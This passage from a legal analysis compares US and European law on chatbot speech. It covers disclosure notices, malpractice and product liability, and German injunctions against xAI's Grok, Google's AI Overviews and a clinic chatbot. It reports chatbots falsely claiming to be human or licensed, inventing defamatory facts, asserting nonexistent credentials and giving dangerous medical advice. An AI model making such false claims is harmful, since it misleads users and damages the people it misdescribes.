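A permanent notice outside the conversation avoids the guesswork. It also leaves the dialogue unchanged, unlike California's label on parody videos, which Judge Mendez thought would ruin the joke. But the character can keep contradicting the notice. Sewell Setzer's Characters insisted that they were real people, and a fourteen-year-old may trust a character he loves more than a line of small print. The case for banning the false claim as well as requiring the notice is therefore strongest for minors.

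### Reminders every few hours

The first notice may tell a user something she did not know, but by the third, the state has to explain why it requires the repetition. A minor who chats without stopping from noon until seven would see at least two reminders under SB 243 and at least six under Washington's hourly rule.

The closest court decision concerns social media. Colorado passed a law requiring platforms to show warnings to users under 18 who spent more than an hour on the platform, according to The New York Sun's *‘Big Tech’ Sues To Stop Colorado Law*. NetChoice sued, and a federal judge blocked the law before it took effect. In Beecher Local's *NetChoice scores legal win in social media warning lawsuit* (2025), NetChoice's lawyer Paul Taske welcomed the decision, saying the government can't force companies to adopt its position on "important and controversial topics".

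On 13 November 2026, NetChoice sued New York over similar warning labels (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). It is also challenging California's labels, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. Neither suit appears to have produced a decision by early December.

The labels in the Colorado case warn about social media's effects on mental health, which researchers dispute. The Colorado decision is therefore a greater threat to SB 243's suggestion that children take a break, which is advice, than to its reminder that the chatbot is not human, which is an undisputed fact. SB 243 allows the rest of the law to stand if a court strikes down one provision, so a judge could try to remove the suggestion and keep the reminder.

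If a court applied *Central Hudson*, California would also need evidence that repetition works. Researchers could show some teenagers one notice and others a notice every three hours, then compare what share of each group believes the character has feelings for them. If the shares were the same, the state would have trouble justifying the extra notices.

### What *Chiles* leaves of malpractice and fraud law

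Honest labels don't improve a chatbot's advice. Emilie could have disclosed that it was software and still recommended the wrong drug, so a state might also want to require medical output to be accurate.

In *Chiles v. Salazar*, Colorado could not save its ban on conversion therapy by calling a counsellor's words treatment. That rules out the easiest defence for a state regulating chatbots. FBT Gibbons' *With Chiles v. Salazar, the Supreme Court Weighs In on Viewpoint Discrimination* notes that the decision does not reach physical techniques such as aversion therapy, but that limit would not help the state because chatbots, like the counsellor, offer only words. If their output is speech, a ban on "substandard AI treatment" would meet the same objection.

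The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished malpractice suits from Colorado's law in *Chiles* because a patient suing for malpractice has to prove that the professional breached a duty and caused an injury, while Colorado could have disciplined Chiles without showing that she had harmed a client. Fraud law also still applies, since the First Amendment has never protected a knowing lie told to obtain a patient's money.

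Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, warned that the majority's reasoning threatens many licensing and malpractice rules in fields where treatment consists of talking, as *The Counselor Will See You Now—And So Will the First Amendment* recounts. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* similarly argues that the ruling greatly reduces the power of professions and governments to limit what practitioners say. These fears seem more justified for rules that ban particular advice in advance than for lawsuits by injured patients.

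A law letting injured users sue over careless medical output would therefore be fairly safe, but a list of forbidden advice would be much riskier. The risk would be greatest if the list favored one viewpoint, for instance by letting chatbots support a teenager's gender transition but not question it.

Malpractice law does not require doctors to be accurate. A doctor who examines a patient carefully but reaches the wrong diagnosis is not liable for the error. Requiring a chatbot's medical output to be true would hold it to a stricter standard than the one for doctors.

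*Chiles* gives Pennsylvania a reason to focus on the chatbot's false claim to hold a licence. If the state argued that discussing depression is itself the unlicensed practice of medicine, it would be regulating talk without proof of injury, and Character Technologies could cite *Chiles* in its defence. The state could reply that Chiles held a licence and that the case did not concern who may practise. But it can avoid the dispute by asking only for an order against the false claim.

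### A mushroom guide and an aeronautical chart

People injured by a chatbot's advice will usually have to sue for negligence or a defective product, because malpractice law covers professionals. Both kinds of claim failed in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), brought by two readers of a mushroom encyclopedia who needed liver transplants. The defendant, Putnam, had bought finished copies of the book from a British publisher and had not written or edited the text.

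The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the book's ideas as a product. It also held that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts, though it may take on that duty, for example by guaranteeing the facts. The judges mentioned "the gentle tug of the First Amendment" as a reason not to create such a duty.

The same court had been much harder on Jeppesen, a company that makes charts for pilots. After an airliner crashed on its approach to Las Vegas in 1964, the insurer argued that Jeppesen's chart was defective. The chart showed the approach in two drawings of the same size, one covering fifteen miles and the other three. Its figures were correct, but in *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) the court accepted that the drawings could mislead a pilot who read them at a glance. Such a chart would meet a requirement to be truthful but violate a requirement not to deceive. In *Brocklesby v. United States*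 (1985), the court upheld Jeppesen's liability for another chart even though the error came from the government's landing procedure.

A pilot flying in cloud follows the chart without questioning it, which helps explain why the court in *Winter* treated charts as tools. The distinction is not perfectly clear, because the mushroom pickers also used their book as a tool. But it protects most books from strict liability, and the court suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might be treated like charts.

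### Suits against OpenAI over medical advice and deception

Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says this led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. The suit could test how the law classifies chatbots, but the court does not appear to have ruled on the merits as of early December 2026.

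OpenAI can cite *Winter* to argue that health information in ordinary sentences counts as an idea, even if it leads to harm. California judges do not have to follow a federal court's view of the state's liability law, but they may find it persuasive. The pastor can respond that Putnam only sold a book someone else had written, while OpenAI built the system that composed the advice. A guide written for general readers also differs from an answer to one man's questions about his own health.

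The chart cases would give him a more generous rule, strict liability, but they fit ChatGPT poorly. ChatGPT has no single technical result to produce, and strict liability would give OpenAI a reason to make it refuse medical questions.

Negligence fits better, and it would keep the suit close to the malpractice claims that *Chiles* left alone. The pastor would have to show what a reasonable developer would have done. It would be strong evidence of carelessness if OpenAI had tested the model on 1,000 descriptions of chest pain and breathlessness, found that it failed to recommend urgent care for 200 of them, and released it unchanged. He would also have to prove that earlier treatment would have prevented his injury.

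A jury can decide whether a careful developer would have let its system tell a man with those symptoms that he could safely wait. The spiritual guidance needs separate treatment, because a jury has no way to determine whether advice to pray was correct, and the First Amendment would give a court good reason to keep that question from the jury.

Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, which went back to state court in September 2026, relies on consumer protection law. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects it to be a model for other plaintiffs and to show lawmakers which chatbot problems they might address by statute. As with the FTC's cases, the strength of a First Amendment defense depends largely on which statements the state calls deceptive. If OpenAI made false claims about ChatGPT's safety to attract customers, the First Amendment would be little obstacle. If Florida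 treats ChatGPT's answers as the deception, the court will have to decide whether those answers are speech, and *Winter* and *Chiles* will both be relevant.

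## Europe's different starting point: the Grok injunction in Hamburg and the EU's rules

Whether a chatbot's answer counts as speech matters less in Europe. Free expression is a fundamental right there too, but courts weigh it against other rights, such as a person's right to their reputation, and they generally give little weight to false statements of fact. In 2025, about seven weeks after xAI's chatbot Grok posted a false claim, a Hamburg court barred the company from repeating it.

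### How Article 10 works

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty binding 46 countries, protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and pass on information. It also attaches "duties and responsibilities" to that freedom and lists the aims for which a state may restrict it, such as protecting public safety, health and the reputation or rights of others. The First Amendment contains no such list, so American judges worked out its exceptions case by case.

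The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg accepts a restriction if:

1. the law sets it out clearly enough for people to foresee the consequences of what they say;
2. it pursues one of the listed aims;
3. it is necessary in a democratic society, which means that it answers a pressing social need and is proportionate to its aim.

The judges decide most cases by asking whether the restriction was proportionate. They consider what someone said, about whom, how much harm it did and how severe the penalty was, and they leave national authorities some latitude. They do not presume that a content-based law is invalid, whereas US courts applying strict scrutiny do.

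The Strasbourg court treats facts and opinions differently. Austria had fined the journalist Peter Michael Lingens for accusing the country's chancellor of the "basest opportunism", because he could not prove it. In *Lingens v. Austria* (1986) the court ruled that the fine violated Article 10, reasoning that a person can prove a fact but not a value judgement. Later decisions added that even an opinion needs some factual basis.

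Germany's Federal Constitutional Court goes further and places deliberate falsehoods of fact outside free speech protection, the rule Justice Kennedy refused to adopt in *Alvarez*. But Article 10 protects some falsehoods. In 1999, just before an election, a Ukrainian lawyer named Sergei Salov handed out a few copies of a forged newspaper reporting that President Leonid Kuchma had died. He received a five-year suspended sentence. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the Strasbourg court found this disproportionate, partly because he had not produced the forgery and had doubted it himself. It added that Article 10 does not prohibit people from discussing information they strongly suspect is untrue.

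### Grok's claim about Campact

On 6 August 2025, Grok replied in German to a user on X with a list of institutions described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included Campact, an association that runs political campaigns. According to the reply, which cited the public broadcaster's news programme and parliamentary reports, a high share of Campact's money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

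The Hamburg Regional Court granted an injunction on 23 September without a hearing. Its short order, LG Hamburg (2025), treats the post as a statement of fact that, in context, harmed the association's reputation. That put the burden of proof on xAI, which had an opportunity to respond but offered no evidence. The judges expected users to give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok described them as based on facts, and did not accept that readers discount what an AI writes.

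The court held xAI responsible because it operated the account and adopted the statements as its own by presenting them there. This avoids most of the argument about authorship in Garcia's case. The court asked only who had put the claim before the public, not whether anyone at xAI had meant to communicate it. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* adds that the court based its jurisdiction on this post, which was in German and concerned a German association, not on Grok's general availability in Germany.

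xAI did not have to pay damages. It had to stop making the claim and cover the costs of the case, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. An American court would probably have treated the same post differently at almost every step:

| Issue | Hamburg | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | xAI had to show that the claim was true | Campact would have to show that it was false |
| Fault | Not needed for an injunction | Actual malice, if Campact counted as a public figure |
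| Harm to reputation | Accepted from the context | Doubtful, since receiving public money is not disgraceful |
| Order before trial | Granted | Almost never available against speech |

The order is a weak precedent on free expression because the court did not weigh xAI's freedom of expression in its reasons. heise online's *LG Hamburg* remarked that xAI could rely on neither freedom of expression nor freedom of the press, but that was the news site's view, not the court's. Grok correctly answered that taxes do not fund Campact when heise online tested it soon after the order. The main proceedings were still pending then, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026.

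### Munich: Google's AI Overviews

A Munich court did weigh Google's free expression in May 2026, in a case much like Wolf River Electric's. Google's autocomplete suggested adding the word for "scam" to searches for a German publisher's online shop, and the AI summary above the results of that search began with "Yes". It connected the publisher with subscription traps and advised readers what to do. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publisher.

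In LG München I (2026), the court held that the AI summary was Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google had argued that it was only displaying other people's information and therefore had to act only on obvious violations brought to its attention. German law gives ordinary search results that protection, partly because nobody could use the internet without them. But people can search the web without AI summaries, and Google could have checked this one against the linked pages. If Google were not responsible, the publisher would have had nobody to sue over the invented connection, because no other website had made it.

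The links did not protect Google either. The court compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page, and reasoned that whoever makes a statement is still responsible for it even if readers could disprove it with further research. It noted that the summary itself contained no hint that it might be unreliable. Judge Cason had relied on such hints when she ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters.

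The judges then sorted the summary's claims into facts and opinions. The alleged link to the other businesses was a false statement of fact, so Google had no legitimate interest in repeating it. "Known for dubious business practices" was an opinion, which German law usually protects even if it is harsh or unreasonable. Google lost on that claim too, because the opinion rested on the false link.

The Munich court accepted that a foreign company like Google can in principle invoke freedom of expression. But it gave that freedom less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and not from anyone's conviction, and because Google offered the summaries mainly as a business. Salib would likewise give AI output less protection than human speech. The court gave little attention to the interests of readers, which are the basis of Volokh and colleagues' strongest argument. Readers gain little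 from an invented scandal, but the court's reasoning would also give less protection to an AI summary that criticised a company fairly.

Google won on two points. The publisher had not disproved a claim that it worked with a debt collector, and the court did not consider that claim damaging enough to shift the burden of proof. The court also refused to ban a conclusion that readers might draw but that the summary had not stated. German law prohibits an implied claim only if it is factual and the reader can hardly avoid inferring it. A general ban on deception would go further than that. The chatbot in the painkiller example, which mentions only that millions of people take the drug without trouble, might escape the German rule if a reader could take the remark as background.

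Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that Google planned to appeal, and no appeal decision appears to have followed by early December. The Munich publisher obtained its injunction about four months after the first false summary. Wolf River, which also wants compensation, has been waiting for a ruling since March 2025.

### Hamm: a clinic's chatbot

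On 12 May 2026, a higher court in Hamm held Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, liable under Germany's law on unfair competition for false sales claims made by its website's chatbot. Two doctors known in the media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick run the company. When asked in April 2025 whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot said yes and offered an appointment. In later answers it gave them two other specialist titles, neither of which exists. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued, published the judgment.

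Aesthetify said a contractor had built the chatbot using only accurate text from the company's website, and the chatbot had worked autonomously. The judges replied that the company had chosen to use the chatbot and could control it, as the company showed by fixing it quickly. They also rejected the argument that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. They thought that many people trust a machine more than a person, and that the company was unlikely to have installed the chatbot if it expected customers to disbelieve it. They left open whether a user who provokes a false answer with a loaded question could still hold the company responsible.

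The FTC could probably reach the same result under Section 5, without proving intent. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no comparable American decision, but pointed to a similar Canadian ruling from 2024 and to AB 316, a 2025 California law. In civil suits, AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The two legal systems therefore differ much less on a company's claims about what it sells than on political statements.

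The German approach comes close to requiring sales chatbots to be truthful, because an innocent error is enough for an injunction. But a first error costs the company fairly little. Aesthetify had to pay the association €260 for its warning letter, plus the costs of the case, and the judgment allows fines only for culpable violations of the order. This partly addresses the concern in *Smith v. California*, since a company does not face a large penalty for an error it knew nothing about.

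Aesthetify fixed the chatbot by instructing it to respond neutrally to questions about specialists and adding a filter that suppressed the word "specialist". But the company had also employed doctors who really were specialists and advertised their qualifications on its website. The filter would presumably stop the chatbot from mentioning those qualifications too, so patients could lose true information along with the false.

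The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In June, CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final, and the higher court does not appear to have ruled since.

### A right to accurate personal data

People can also use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It requires whoever processes personal data to keep it accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. A person can invoke this rule even if the error hasn't harmed their reputation and nobody else has seen it. The Munich publisher could not use the GDPR because it protects only human beings.

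In April 2024 the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed a complaint under the rule with Austria's data protection authority, on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by blocking other information about him.

The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but the answer included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. ChatGPT stopped giving that answer after OpenAI connected it to web search. noyb argued that the false information might remain in the model, and asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete it and to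 fine the company.

It is unclear whether either complaint has led to a final decision. A regulator would first have to decide whether a model "contains" a false statement that it may generate in one conversation and not in the next, and then whether suppressing the statement counts as correcting it. OpenAI's warnings about errors may not protect it much from these complaints, because a task force of European data protection authorities concluded in May 2024 that such warnings are useful but do not satisfy the accuracy principle.

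In the United States, the man with the wrong birthday would have no defamation claim, because the mistake does not harm his reputation. Holmen could point to a serious accusation, but he would have no claim if only he had seen it, because defamation requires publication to a third party. American law does impose accuracy duties on some companies that handle personal information, such as credit bureaus, which must follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. A similar duty covering everything a chatbot writes about anyone would also apply to statements about politics and history, and a court that treated chatbot output as speech would review the duty much more strictly in those areas. The GDPR protects speech by requiring EU countries to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression.

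### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of AI systems that interact with people to design them so that users know they are dealing with AI. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. A provider can omit it if, in the circumstances, it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are dealing with AI.

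This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act. The proposal offered existing systems more time to meet a separate duty to mark synthetic content in machine-readable form, but did not change the date for the notice. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

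An American law like Article 50 would probably pass the *Zauderer* test, and California's rule for companion chatbots already depends on whether a reasonable person would be fooled into thinking the chatbot is human. Article 50 would not have stopped Emilie, the Character.AI psychiatrist chatbot, from claiming a medical licence once users knew it was software. Germany's unfair competition law, which Aesthetify was found to have broken, is better suited to that claim.

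Article 50 also requires anyone who uses AI professionally to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. If the work is evidently satirical or artistic, the disclosure only has to be made in a way that doesn't spoil its display or enjoyment. Christopher Kohls could probably have met that standard with a line in the description of his Kamala Harris video. That line would not have spoiled the joke, as California's label would have. An American court that followed Judge Mendez would still apply strict scrutiny to such a rule.

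### No general duty to tell the truth

The Hamburg order forbids a company to repeat a single false claim about an association. Campact's managing director, Astrid Deilmann, interpreted it much more broadly, welcoming it as a sign that even chatbots like Grok are "committed to the truth", according to heise online.

Suppose a general-purpose assistant tells a German homeowner that heat pumps stop working below freezing. The claim is false, but it does not concern an identifiable person or company, so neither personality rights nor the GDPR applies. Unfair competition law probably doesn't apply either, because the developer is not promoting a product. Article 50 of the AI Act is satisfied if the homeowner knows that he is talking to AI. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy from high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but an ordinary chatbot is not one of them.

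The EU's Digital Services Act comes somewhat closer to a general duty. It makes the largest online platforms assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to public debate. ADVANT Beiten's *AI Briefing February 2026* (2026) lists a European Commission investigation of X over the risks posed by Grok. But a platform can comply with a duty to manage risks even if some of its chatbot's answers are false.

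Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed their broader legal duty because they found gaps like these. Such a duty would be more likely to survive a challenge under Article 10 than under the First Amendment, particularly if it required reasonable efforts to reduce errors rather than punishing each one. Its drafters would still have to tie it to one of the aims listed in Article 10, which do not include truth for its own sake. Protecting health, for example, could justify a rule about drug doses.
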